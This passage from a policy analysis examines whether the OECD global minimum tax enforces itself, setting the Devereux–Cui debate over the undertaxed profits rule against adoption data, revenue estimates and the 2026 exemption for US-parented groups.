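Fuest and Neumeier conclude that Germany would benefit, because its tax revenue rises either way. Cui interprets the same estimates as a loss, because Germany lets other countries take €5.1–6.7 billion from German companies in order to raise €1.7–1.9 billion from them itself.

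That comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because profit that returns to Germany no longer bears a top-up abroad. With the permanent 5% allowance, Fuest and Neumeier estimate that Germany would gain €6.9 billion if companies shift less profit and low-tax countries do nothing. About €1.8 billion of this comes from the returning profit. The other €5.1 billion is top-up tax that foreign governments could take, compared with €5.6 billion if companies did not change their behaviour. Most of the loss Cui describes therefore remains, assuming that profit shifting falls by the same amount whether or not foreign governments take the top-up.

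Cui argues that the backstop still gives U no reason to adopt the income inclusion rule. If the backstop has already led Z to adopt a domestic top-up tax, U has nothing left to collect. If it hasn't, Z will adopt one once U adopts the income inclusion rule. Either way, U's companies pay the tax to Z.

The argument is right about the revenue, but the last two rows of the table show the same loss for U. Once X and Y have the backstop, U cannot restore the outcome in the first row by staying out. It can only choose which foreign government its companies pay. Cui compares the minimum tax with having no rules, while Devereux compares it with a world where other countries already enforce them. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether X and Y would adopt the backstop and keep it.

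### Cui's three investments

Cui also doubts that the backstop gives Z a reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax, and tests this with a multinational, M, that requires a return of at least 10% and can always earn 10% elsewhere. X and Z each offer M a project that costs $100. Z's low tax works like a subsidy of $1, and X's backstop takes back $1 for every $1 of subsidy M receives in Z.

| Case | Z's project without the subsidy | X's project without the backstop | Result if Z keeps the subsidy |
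|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $12 | M stays out of Z |
| 2 | $9 | $10 | M may invest in Z and leave X |
| 3 | $10 | $12 | M invests in both and gains nothing from the subsidy |

In case 1, Z's project is worthwhile only with the subsidy. If M invests in Z, it earns 10 there but only 11 in X, a total of 21. If it stays out of Z, it earns the full 12 in X and 10 from investing the other $100 elsewhere, a total of 22. M therefore stays out, and it would also stay out if Z withdrew the subsidy. The backstop has hurt Z, but a domestic top-up tax would not help, so Z has no reason to adopt one.

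In case 2, the project in X is barely worthwhile, so any extra tax makes it not worth doing. M can take the subsidised project in Z and replace the one in X with another that earns 10 in a country without the backstop. X then loses an investment without changing anything in Z.

In Case 3, Z can save $1 by withdrawing its subsidy. M invests in both countries and earns 22 whether or not Z pays the subsidy, because X takes back whatever Z gives. But Cui objects that the backstop gives Z no new reason to withdraw the subsidy. M would have accepted a return of 10 in Z from the start, so Z should have withdrawn it long ago.

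Cui allows one exception. Suppose the subsidised project is in U, the parent's own country. The subsidy only moves money between U's government and U's company, so U loses no national income by ending it. If U keeps the subsidy, X takes $1 from the company and U is $1 poorer. U therefore gains by adopting a domestic top-up tax on low-taxed profit earned in U. This case is the closest parallel to a home state without a safety floor, so it may matter more than Cui's general rule for the later comparison.

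The three cases support a weaker conclusion than the one Cui draws. In case 1, the low-tax country, Z, refuses to adopt the standard, but its subsidy no longer attracts anyone. That may be enough for countries that want to stop Z from drawing investment away.

Case 2 depends on X being the only country that enforces. Under the Model Rules formula, if M closes its business in Y while X still has the backstop, X collects Y's share as well, so M's total top-up stays at 9.5 unless its business in X is too small to bear the whole charge. To escape the top-up, M would have to leave every country that has the backstop. This is why the overlap in Simmler's data matters, and it also weakens Cui's claim that a country could achieve as much by raising its ordinary tax on M, because if Y did that alone, M could avoid the increase by leaving.

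Case 3 leaves out competition for paper profit. Suppose Z and another haven, W, both charge no tax, and a group books 100 of royalties in Z. Without the backstop, if Z alone starts to charge 15%, the group moves the patent to W, so Z has good reason not to tax the royalties. With the backstop, the group owes 15 in top-up tax wherever it books the royalties. Moving the patent would save it nothing, so Z can collect the 15 without losing the profit. Cui's answer therefore applies better to a factory that would have come anyway than to a patent.

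### Revenue, national income and headquarters

A government that cares only about revenue will agree with Fuest and Neumeier, and one that gives a company's profit the same weight as its own budget will agree with Cui. Most governments are probably somewhere in between. On the German figures with the permanent allowance, the owners of German multinationals would pay about €5.1 billion more to foreign governments and €1.8 billion more to Germany, a total of €6.9 billion. If Germans own all the shares, the deal is worthwhile only for a government that values €1 of revenue as much as at least €3.80 or so of shareholders' income.

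Devereux notes that investors around the world own large multinationals, so it is unclear who benefits when a country favours its "own" companies. Suppose foreigners own half the shares. German shareholders then lose €3.45 billion and the treasury gains €1.8 billion, so national income still falls by €1.65 billion. To break even, the government would have to value €1 of revenue at only about €1.90 of shareholders' income. Foreign ownership therefore shrinks the loss Cui estimates considerably, but it would have to reach about three quarters to remove it.

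Germany went ahead with the minimum tax after its government was told that most of the money could go to other countries, which is awkward for Cui's assumption. In March 2022 the ifo Institute's *Germany to Earn EUR 1.6–6.2 Billion in Additional Tax Revenue* (2022) reported a study for the finance ministry, which put the gain at only €1.6 billion a year if low-tax countries collected the top-up themselves. Six months later, Germany joined France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain in promising to introduce the tax "by any possible means". By July 2023 the estimate was €1.5–1.7 billion, according to the ifo Institute's *OECD Reform of Corporate Taxes Brings Germany Additional Revenue* (2023).

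Cui concedes that such governments need another explanation and suggests a shared goal, a mistake, or the interests of particular politicians and officials. Revenue was probably not the main motive either, because the sums are too small. A wish to limit profit shifting and tax competition fits the record better, but a later government might not share that political preference.

Supporters claim a larger indirect gain, because with a floor under tax competition, countries like Germany could raise their own rates and lose less investment. Cui replies that nobody has shown this to be worth tens of billions a year, and that companies still have a reason to shift profit because 15% is well below the rate in many parent countries. *The Global Minimum Tax Raises More Revenues than You Think* (2022) finds a further offset in its model. When profit shifting falls, each real investment becomes more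 valuable to the country that hosts it, so countries compete harder for it.

Both sides' arguments also depend on how easily parent companies move their headquarters to avoid tax. If they move easily, no country can safely adopt the income inclusion rule without the backstop, so the backstop is valuable. If they rarely move, a country could tax its own multinationals' foreign profit without help from X and Y, as many already do to a limited extent.

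Cui finds little evidence that parent companies move. The usual examples are cross-border mergers, which happen for many reasons, and inversions, in which a US company places a new parent in a low-tax country. Inversions are largely an American phenomenon and usually move a holding company without its managers and offices. That matters for jobs but less for this tax, which depends on where the parent company is resident, so moving a holding company may be enough to avoid it. Devereux adds that the United States tightened its rules against inversions after 2017 but could apply them only to companies already there, and new companies can choose another country from the start. The evidence is too thin to say how much protection the backstop provides.

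No one seems to have replied directly to Cui's argument in print, but Cui does answer an earlier objection from Kimberly Clausing, who served in the Biden administration's Treasury. Clausing argued that Z was always free to tax profit earned in Z, so U cannot complain of losing the revenue. Cui answers that Z had chosen not to tax it and reversed that choice only because of the minimum tax. Cui is right about what causes the loss, but this gives U no claim to the money.

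The gains for low-tax countries are also uncertain. In a 2025 version of their model, Chen and Sun find that the large country gains from the minimum tax, while the small country's revenue may rise or fall. Parada, in *Global Minimum Taxation*, argues that the supposed benefits for developing countries rest on unconvincing premises, including that all their tax incentives are equally inefficient. A country that used a low rate to make up for poor roads or a distant location may be worse off even if it collects the top-up. It may still prefer to collect the top-up itself rather than let another country do it.

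Devereux's case is weakest on why X and Y would keep the backstop, as Devereux partly acknowledges. If the threat works, U and Z adopt their own rules and the backstop collects little or nothing, but X and Y still have to pass the law, train officials and process the returns. Each may prefer to leave that to others, and if enough do, U loses its reason to keep the income inclusion rule and Z its reason to keep the domestic top-up tax. Devereux expects some countries to bear the expense if it is small, and only a few large ones need to. Countries would have less reason to keep the backstop if U retaliated against those that used it, a risk Devereux mentioned in 2022 and thought unlikely.

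### Four conditions for a self-enforcing minimum

Devereux's and Cui's arguments imply four conditions under which a minimum is self-enforcing, though neither gives a general test. These conditions apply to any standard that some states want to enforce on companies from a state that has not adopted it.

1. **Reach.** The enforcing state can get at something the company owns or sells. X can charge M only if M has a company in X, and only up to what M would lose by leaving.
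2. **Gain.** Enforcing pays the state that does it, after the cost of administration, lost investment and any retaliation. The backstop brings in revenue when U and Z stay out but almost none once they comply.
3. **Cancellation.** Enforcement removes the advantage that the company gets from the lax state. X's charge takes back the subsidy in cases 1 and 3, while refundable credits let Z preserve part of it.
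4. **Pre-emption.** The lax state can end the enforcement by adopting the standard itself, and is better off doing so. Z can keep the 9.5 that would otherwise go abroad, and U can do the same with low-taxed profit at home. For profit that U's companies earn in Z, U can stop X and Y from collecting, but Z may then take the money first.

A minimum can meet some of these conditions without the others. If it has only reach and cancellation, enforcing states can take away a lax state's advantage for as long as they are willing to bear the burden of enforcement, but the lax state has no reason to change its law. Pre-emption gives it a reason, but only while it expects the enforcing states to keep enforcing.

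## How many countries adopted the tax and what it changed

The first countries began applying the global minimum tax in 2024, so there are now about three years of evidence. Most adopters collect the top-up tax on profit earned within their own borders. Far fewer have adopted the backstop, and the argument that the tax enforces itself depends on it.

### Adoption, rule by rule

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) surveyed the laws of 218 countries and territories as of the end of May 2026. The table shows how many had each rule in force.

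| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Income inclusion rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Undertaxed profits rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

In 2026, 33 of the 218 had all three rules, 30 had one or two, and 155 had none.

The OECD's official count is lower. Its central record lists the laws that governments treat as qualified when they apply the rule order. In May 2026 it contained 50 domestic top-up taxes and 44 income inclusion rules, according to the OECD's *Global minimum tax release of a common understanding of implementing jurisdictions* (2026). A law is listed only after its government has certified it and completed an agreed process. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* says that a law missing from the list may still qualify. However, the OECD's record includes a domestic top-up tax for Oman and the survey does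 not, so the survey may be off by a country or two.

European Union law accounts for much of the adoption. Of the 33 countries with the backstop, 22 are EU members bound by the directive. The other five EU members, which have few parent companies, used an option to postpone the two cross-border rules. Outside the EU, 25 countries and territories have the income inclusion rule, but only 11 also have the backstop: Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Norway, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

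Every G7 country except the United States has the backstop. Devereux thought the G7 would probably be large enough to bring in the other countries, but the United States obtained an exemption for its companies instead of joining. China and India had also adopted none of the three rules by the end of May 2026.

China seems to face little pressure to change its position. Koch and colleagues checked the annual reports of five of the largest Chinese multinationals. Tencent, Alibaba and the bank ICBC expected no material effect on their taxes. The carmaker BYD had set aside 9.4 million yuan (about €1.2 million) for top-up tax, or 0.02% of its profit. This may be partly because these companies already pay enough tax, since Tencent's and Alibaba's overall rates are above 15%. But none of the five largest destinations for Chinese investment abroad has the backstop, which fits the earlier finding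 that it reaches Chinese groups poorly.

### How low-tax countries responded

Five well-known low-tax locations all chose to collect the top-up themselves, as the survey's data show.

| | Headline rate, 2025 | Domestic top-up tax | Income inclusion rule | Undertaxed profits rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 12.5% | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Switzerland | 17.5% | 2024 | 2025 | none |
| Singapore | 17% | 2025 | 2025 | none |
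| Hong Kong | 16.5% | 2025 | 2025 | none |
| United Arab Emirates | 9% | 2025 | none | none |

The top-up still matters in the three places with headline rates above 15% because they offer tax incentives and some Swiss cantons charge less than 15%.

Ireland had to adopt the rules under the EU directive, but its government now presents them as a source of revenue. Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The long-term figure is nearly twice the ifo Institute's forecast for Germany, a much larger economy. Both figures are forecasts, but they support the prediction that much of the revenue would go to the countries where groups book their profit.

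The United Arab Emirates had no general corporate tax until June 2023, when it introduced one at 9%. The government linked the new tax to international tax developments and to its support for the global minimum. It added the domestic top-up tax in 2025. It issued a further regulation in August 2026, which the finance ministry said was aimed at international tax transparency (The National, *UAE issues new regulation for top-up tax on large corporations*, 2026).

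Singapore's government has been open about wanting to keep attracting investors. In its 2026 budget statement, it stressed that tax incentives remain important and announced changes to fit them to the new rules. Switzerland and Hong Kong adopted the same two rules as Singapore. Mason read the Swiss decision as an attempt to collect money that other countries would otherwise take, and Hong Kong's choice is consistent with that motive. All three have good reason to avoid the backstop, which would raise taxes on the local subsidiaries of the foreign groups they want to attract.

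Some smaller jurisdictions tax these profits in other ways. Bermuda introduced a 15% corporate tax in 2025 that applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold. The survey counts Bermuda among the 155 without any of the rules, although its tax has much the same effect as a domestic top-up tax. Malta charges 35% but refunds up to six sevenths of that to shareholders, which can bring the effective rate down to 5%. Since September 2025, companies there have been able to choose a final rate of 15% without a refund. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands still have neither a corporate tax nor a top-up tax.

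Barbados seems to have tried something close to the selective charge that Cui described. The tracking site OECD Pillars reports that in July 2026 the government issued guidance on a "conditional" domestic top-up tax for the 2024 financial year. The guidance covers groups in which a parent subject to an income inclusion rule holds some of the Barbados companies, while the others face neither that rule nor the backstop. Taxing only profits that another country would otherwise tax lets a country stay as attractive to companies as possible.

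Koch and colleagues also tested whether countries respond to each other's rules. For each of 104 countries, they looked at the ten countries that invest most there. A country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax if the share of those ten with an income inclusion rule was 10 points higher. They found no similar effect for the backstop.

Their result fits Devereux's claim that the income inclusion rule gives low-tax countries a reason to collect first, but it has two weaknesses. EU countries invest heavily in one another and adopted the rules under the same directive, and the regression doesn't separately control for EU membership. Every country with the backstop also has the income inclusion rule, so the two effects are hard to separate. Finding no effect from the backstop is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

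### Forecasts and first estimates of revenue

Large groups had to file their first returns by 30 June 2026, for the 2024 financial year. According to RegFollower (2026), 37 countries and territories applied the rules that year, and 33 expected to have a working portal in time to accept a return on behalf of the others. Governments agreed to waive local penalties for groups that filed this way, provided tax authorities exchange the returns by 31 December 2026.

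Enforcement is uneven in countries that started later. Indonesia, whose rules began in 2025, had identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to be covered, but only 25% had complied by October 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

With so few returns processed, the main revenue figures are still estimates. The OECD has changed its own several times.

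| Published | What the figure covers | $ billion a year | Share of corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Forecast | 150 | – |
| January 2023 | Forecast | 220 | 9% |
| 2024 | Forecast | 155–192 | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026 | Forecast that allows for the 2026 exemptions | 91–155 | 3.2–5.4% |
| July 2026 | Estimate for 2024 alone | 90–124 | 2.4–3.4% |

The first two figures come from International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives the new forecast, and Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses* gives the 2024 estimate.

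Adam Michel, director of tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the falling numbers as evidence against the tax. His *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026) puts first-year revenue at about a third of the 2023 forecast. That is correct for the share of corporate tax revenue, but in dollars the estimate is 41–56% of the forecast. The two July 2026 percentages are also shares of different totals, since $124 billion is 3.4% of about $3.6 trillion and $155 billion is 5.4% of about $2.9 trillion. First-year revenue in dollars is already within the range of the new long-run forecast.

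The first year was also only a partial test, because no country applied the backstop in 2024 and Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates had not yet started their domestic top-up taxes. Michel argues more convincingly that the early forecasts assumed nearly every country would join and allowed too little for exemptions.

### Effects on companies' taxes and investment

The estimate for 2024 comes from an OECD working paper, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*. It uses published accounts for 2022 to 2024 to compare multinational groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. If the two sets of groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any new gap between them is an effect of the tax.

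Effective tax rates rose by 1–2 percentage points among groups above the threshold, relative to those below it. Investment and employment did not decline significantly. The revenue figure applies the rise in tax rates to companies' profits, so it is calculated from accounts rather than from payments to governments. It also assumes that groups near the threshold represent the largest multinationals, which earn far more and often have more complicated tax arrangements.

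Michel replies that one year is too short to detect an effect on investment. Based on other researchers' estimates of how investment responds to taxes, Michel expects it to fall by about 8%. This figure is a projection, but a fall is still possible even though investment didn't decline in 2024, because companies plan factories and data centres years ahead. The accounts also cover whole corporate groups, so this method can't show whether the tax has changed where companies invest. If a company moved a factory from Germany to Hungary, its total investment could stay the same.

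The largest increases in effective tax rates occurred in groups whose parent's country had an income inclusion rule. Michel concludes that governments could have achieved much the same by taxing their own multinationals, without a coordinated system. The 2024 data can't settle that either, because they reflect the rule's effects when governments expected others to adopt it and the backstop to follow a year later. Devereux and Cui disagree about whether parent countries would have kept the rule without that prospect.

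There is less direct evidence on profit shifting. In July 2026 the OECD (2026) estimated that the tax would reduce profit shifting by 22.6–44.6% compared with a world without the tax. Using the same model, it predicted that effective tax rates would rise by 5.5–6.9 percentage points in investment hubs and by 2.8–3.7 points in the average country. These are long-run predictions, and the wide first range shows how uncertain they are.

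Receipts from top-up taxes alone may understate how much revenue a country gains from the minimum tax. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (Boukal, Janský and Palanský, 2025) uses Slovak tax data and projects that top-up taxes will make up 45% of the country's increase in revenue, or €53 million. This implies a total increase of about €118 million.

### How countries still compete

The largest low-tax economies have so far not cut their ordinary corporate tax to rely on the top-up instead, which Devereux and Vella thought some might do. Ireland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Qatar kept their rates unchanged between 2021 and 2025, and the United Arab Emirates raised its rate. Across the 33 countries and territories with rates below 15% in 2021, the average rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. One likely reason not to cut is that a zero rate would lose the tax on companies too small for the top-up.

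The G7 average rate also rose, from 27.0% in 2021 to 29.1% by 2025, after falling from 31.5% in 2015. Koch and colleagues caution that governments also needed money after the COVID-19 pandemic, so the minimum tax may explain only part of the change.

Countries now compete through incentives instead, particularly tax credits that the rules count as income. Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore have all introduced or redesigned credits to get this treatment. Some are refundable, and others can be sold. Bermuda followed its new 15% tax with credits aimed mainly at multinational insurers. These credits depend partly on how many people a company employs there.

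Governments can also cut taxes that don't count towards the effective rate. Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 and pays 15 in income tax. If the government lowers its property tax by 5, its profit rises to 105 and its income tax to 15.75. The subsidiary keeps 4.25 of the 5, and no top-up is due because its effective rate is still 15%. Moving incentives into value added tax for this reason has come up in policy discussions in China. Other governments could offer skilled employees relief on their personal income tax.

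The January 2026 package gave governments more room to compete in this way. It added a safe harbour for certain tax incentives tied to real activity, including some refundable and transferable credits. A safe harbour shields a group from some or all of the top-up. The OECD's lower revenue forecast takes into account both this safe harbour and the exemption for US groups.

Older incentives have changed less. Koch and colleagues compared special low rates for income from patents and similar property in 32 tax systems and found few changes between 2020 and 2024. Groups below the threshold can still benefit fully from these rates.

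Poorer countries may find it harder to adapt. Many have relied on tax holidays, which are simple to run and, unlike refundable credits, require no cash payments. The top-up tax cancels much of a holiday's value for large multinational groups. Vietnam, which has had a domestic top-up tax since 2024, has been looking for alternatives to its older incentives.

### Whether less profit shifting means more competition for investment

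Adam Kern, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) that the tax could intensify the competition it was supposed to limit. He starts from the premise that profit shifting makes companies less sensitive to tax rates where they invest. If a company can move most of its profit to a haven, it saves little by building its factory in a low-tax country.

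Suppose a company will earn 100 from a factory in either country B, which taxes profit at 25%, or country C, which taxes it at 15%. It can move 80 of the profit to a haven for 9 in fees and reorganisation costs. The table shows its total cost in tax and fees, ignoring the allowance for payroll and assets.

| | Factory in B | Factory in C | Saving from choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven profit is untaxed | 14 | 12 | 2 |
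| Haven profit bears 15% | 25 | 15 | 10 |

When the haven is untaxed, the company in B pays 5 in tax on the 20 it leaves there and spends 9 moving the rest. Once profit in the haven is taxed at 15%, moving it would raise the total to 26, so the company leaves everything in B and pays 25. Choosing C instead now saves five times as much as before, which puts more pressure on B to cut its rate.

In Kern's analysis, whether B ends up better off depends on the ratio of excess profit to immobile profit, which is profit that stays where it is despite the differences in tax rates that competition creates. More excess profit increases the gain from stopping profit shifting, while more immobile profit increases the loss when governments cut their rates, because they also give up tax on profit that would never have left.

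Suppose B cuts its rate to 20%, which is enough to keep the factory. If B has 200 of immobile profit, its revenue rises from 55 when the company shifted profit to 60 after the reform and the rate cut. If B has 400 of immobile profit, its revenue falls from 105 to 100. The factory is the same in both cases, so the larger immobile base turns B's gain into a loss.

Kern finds evidence, which Kern calls only suggestive, that immobile profit exceeds excess profit. If so, the tax as it stands may do substantial harm. As remedies, Kern proposes taxing more of companies' profit, letting groups offset high taxes in one country against low taxes in another, or lowering the minimum rate.

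The record so far gives this argument mixed support. Headline tax rates have not resumed their fall, as they might have if governments were competing harder for factories. But the new credits, which would not show up in headline rates, are the kind of competition Kern expects, though they may only replace incentives that the top-up made useless. Koch and colleagues note that US investment in Singapore grew by 77% between 2020 and 2024, but Singapore's top-up tax began only in 2025, so that growth is little evidence for either explanation. A proper test would require several years of country-by-country data on where groups invest.

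### Which predictions have held up

Devereux's prediction about low-tax countries has been mostly right so far. Of the 22 places that Koch and colleagues classify as tax havens, 14 now have a domestic top-up tax. The prediction that competition would shift to real investment and credits also fits what governments have done, although the effect of that shift on where companies invest is still unknown.

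Cui expected early adopters to repeal their rules once they saw the money going elsewhere, but the number of countries with each rule has grown every year. Cui's doubts about the backstop look better supported. Only five of the 22 havens have it, and four of those are EU members that had to adopt it. Outside the EU, most governments with an income inclusion rule have not adopted the backstop themselves, a weakness that Devereux had partly acknowledged.

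Three years is a short time to judge whether the rules are self-enforcing, and the incentives changed in 2026. If a low-tax country drops its domestic top-up tax, other countries can no longer use the common rules to collect the money from groups with a US parent. Koch and colleagues warn that havens may therefore have less reason to keep those taxes.

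## The United States exemption and the legal challenge to the backstop

Countries began to apply the backstop in 2025 and agreed a year later to stop applying it to groups with a US parent. Devereux had expected the threat of the backstop to bring large home states into the system, but the United States responded with its own threat.

### How the United States obtained the exemption

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that the OECD agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He also told the Treasury to look for foreign taxes that reached beyond a country's borders or fell disproportionately on American companies, and to propose responses.

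In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained such a measure, section 899, which soon became known as the "revenge tax". It would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries with the undertaxed profits rule or certain other taxes, such as digital services taxes. The rates would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to a cap. If X had kept the backstop, a company from X with a branch in the United States would have paid 26% instead of 21% in the first year and 31% in the second, even if X had collected nothing from American groups.

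On 28 June the G7 governments announced a compromise. US-parented groups would be exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, and the American system would operate "side by side" with the common one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the stated reason was that US law already taxed these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Congress dropped section 899 from the bill, which became law on 4 July.

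The G7 could not change the common rules alone, and the wider group of governments that had negotiated them needed another six months. The accounting firm RSM (2026) reports that 147 members agreed to the package on 5 January 2026. According to EY, those that already had the minimum tax in their own law committed to implementing the exemption.

Devereux had written in a 2022 footnote that retaliation by a future US government against countries that used the backstop might strongly affect "whether other countries continued to implement a UTPR". Devereux thought retaliation unlikely because all major countries, including the United States, had supported the agreement in principle. But after a change of government, the United States, which had been one of the agreement's main sponsors, became its main opponent.

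The threat of retaliation remained after the deal. Mayer Brown expects that prompt enactment abroad will make Congress less likely to return to retaliatory taxes. Republican tax leaders praised the agreement but intend to watch how other countries carry it out, according to Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026) reported that Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, welcomed the package partly because it "averts potential retaliatory tax measures".

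### What the exemption covers

For financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, a group whose ultimate parent is in the United States can elect to owe no top-up tax in any country under the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule. The election also protects holding companies in the middle of the group, so V, in the earlier example, could no longer tax its holding company on the low-taxed profit in Z. A group whose ultimate parent is elsewhere can't get the exemption by putting an American holding company above its foreign subsidiaries.

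Domestic top-up taxes still apply, so if U is the United States, Z can collect the $9.5 million on the subsidiary's profit. If Z doesn't, no other country can collect it as top-up tax.

The package also contains a narrower safe harbour, which turns off the backstop for profit in the parent's own country but leaves both cross-border rules in place for profit earned elsewhere. In the earlier example, the parent earned $200 million in U at an effective rate of 9%, which produced a top-up of $11.4 million. The table shows who can collect each amount if the country where the profit arises does not.

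| Status of the parent's country, U | Top-up of 9.5 on profit in Z | Top-up of 11.4 on profit in U |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | U, otherwise X and Y | X and Y |
| Safe harbour for profit in U only | U, otherwise X and Y | Nobody |
| Side-by-side arrangement | Nobody | Nobody |

Both exemptions remove the pressure on U to tax low-taxed profit at home. That was the only case where Cui accepted that the backstop gives a country a reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax.

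To qualify for either exemption, a country needs a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20%, including local taxes. It also needs either a domestic top-up tax or a minimum tax of at least 15% on accounting profit that covers a substantial part of large groups' income. There must also be no material risk that these groups pay less than 15% on their domestic profit overall.

The side-by-side arrangement also requires the country to tax foreign income on a broad base, guard against profit shifting and leave no material risk that groups pay less than 15% on their foreign profit overall. The country must credit other countries' domestic top-up taxes on the same terms as other foreign income taxes.

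The word "overall" matters because the common rules calculate the top-up separately for each country, while the US minimum tax on foreign income pools all countries together. From 2026 the US tax charges 12.6% before credits, and companies can subtract 90% of their foreign taxes from the bill. The table compares two US groups after Z gives up its domestic top-up tax. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the finer points of US law are left out. The first group earns foreign profit of 100, all of it in Z. The second earns 100 in Z and another 100 in X, which taxes that profit at 25%.

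| | Profit in Z only | Profit in Z and X |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign taxes | 5 | 30 |
| US tax before credits | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Credit for foreign taxes | 4.5 | 27 |
| US tax due | 8.1 | 0 |
| Group's saving because Z no longer collects 9.5 | 1.4 | 9.5 |

The first group would owe no US tax on this profit if Z still collected the top-up. Without it, the United States collects 8.1, so Z gives up 9.5 to save the group 1.4. The second group keeps the whole 9.5, because the taxes it pays in X also cover the US charge on its profit in Z. US law therefore discourages Z from dropping the tax for some groups but not for others.

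In January 2026 the United States was the only country with side-by-side status, and no country had yet qualified for the narrower safe harbour. Other governments can ask the Inclusive Framework to assess their systems. Mayer Brown says that some governments may remodel their tax laws on the American ones, or that groups based elsewhere may move their parent company to the United States.

The United States could also lose its eligibility. Mayer Brown infers that eligibility depends on Congress keeping the existing minimum tax on large companies' accounting profit, or a similar tax, and not substantially cutting the ordinary corporate rate. RSM says the package includes plans for future reviews, and EY reports that governments are still working on rules to protect the system's integrity.

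### Putting the exemption into national law

The exemption takes the form of guidance on the Model Rules. The OECD included it in the new edition of the Commentary published on 28 May 2026, as RegFollower reported, but countries still have to implement it.

A change to the EU directive would have required another unanimous vote. The EU appears to rely instead on Article 32 of the directive, which already provides for safe harbours, according to Mondaq's *Tax trends and developments for MNEs in 2026*. The Mondaq article leaves open how well that legal basis would hold up. National governments are also amending their own laws. A Dutch bill of 15 September 2026, *Wijziging van de Wet minimumbelasting 2024* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), would add the package's safe harbours to the country's minimum tax law. The bill came more than eight months after the exemption's starting date. The United Kingdom has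 also signalled that it will adopt parts of the package.

If constitutional or legislative obstacles delay a country, its backstop may continue to apply to US groups, but the package limits what that country can collect. Suppose Y has enacted the exemption and X has not. Under the original formula, X's share of the 9.5 would rise from 60% to 100% once Y withdrew. Under the package, X can still take only 60%, or 5.7, and the other 3.8 goes uncollected. A country that keeps enforcing the backstop against US groups therefore no longer gains revenue when others stop.

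### Whether domestic top-up taxes are enough

Supporters of the deal argue that the minimum tax survives because countries keep their domestic top-up taxes. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that the package protects countries' ability "to have first taxing rights over income generated in their jurisdictions", as quoted in IBFD's *OECD Announces Safe Harbours and Incentive Alignment in Pillar Two Package*. The European Commission also says that the package safeguards minimum taxation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package*. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) describes the aim as preserving the objectives of the tax while letting it coexist with the American system.

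The package gives low-tax countries a strong reason to keep collecting from US groups, because a domestic top-up tax that exempts groups under the side-by-side arrangement loses its qualified status. Z therefore can't spare US groups through the selective charge Cui described and still keep its place in the rule order.

Suppose Z collects $9.5 million from each of ten groups, four of them American, for a total of $95 million. If Z exempts the American groups, its tax no longer qualifies, and other countries may charge the remaining six again on the same profit. If Z repeals the tax, it loses all $95 million. Other countries can then collect the $57 million that the six groups owed, so those groups save nothing. Only the American groups can benefit, by at most $38 million.

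The calculation changes if nine of the ten groups are American. Repeal would then cost Z $95 million in revenue, but up to $85.5 million of that would be a tax cut for companies Z wants to attract. Countries that depend on American groups therefore have more reason to repeal the minimum than countries that host groups from many places.

Critics can point out that Devereux's argument that low-tax countries have a reason to collect the top-up depends on the large parent countries taking it otherwise. If a US group has enough foreign tax credits, no other country will collect it. If the haven W drops its domestic top-up tax, such a group can save $9.5 million by moving its patent there from Z, and Z again has a reason to match W's rate.

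The evidence so far favours the supporters, since more countries had a domestic top-up tax in 2026 than in 2025. But Koch and colleagues' count ends in May, only five months after the exemption began, and governments rarely repeal a new tax that quickly. Some may also keep the tax because they have come to rely on the revenue, rather than because of the threat that originally persuaded them to adopt it.

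### Retaliation as a fifth condition

The dispute between Devereux and Cui produced four conditions for a self-enforcing minimum. One of them, that enforcement must pay, already includes the cost of retaliation, but the American campaign shows why retaliation needs its own condition. X can gain at most its share of the top-up from the backstop. Its losses under section 899 would have depended on how much its companies and investors earned in the United States, and could have been far larger than that gain. A home state with a large market can also threaten tariffs or other penalties that have nothing to do with tax.

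The fifth condition, endurance, is that the enforcing states can withstand retaliation by the home state. This depends partly on how they divide the proceeds. Suppose the United States threatens X and Y with losses of 8 each unless they exempt its groups. X collects only 5.7 from the backstop, so it gives in. Under the original formula, Y's share then rises from 3.8 to 9.5, which is more than it would lose, so Y does better to keep the backstop. Under the package, Y's share stays at 3.8, so Y gives in too.

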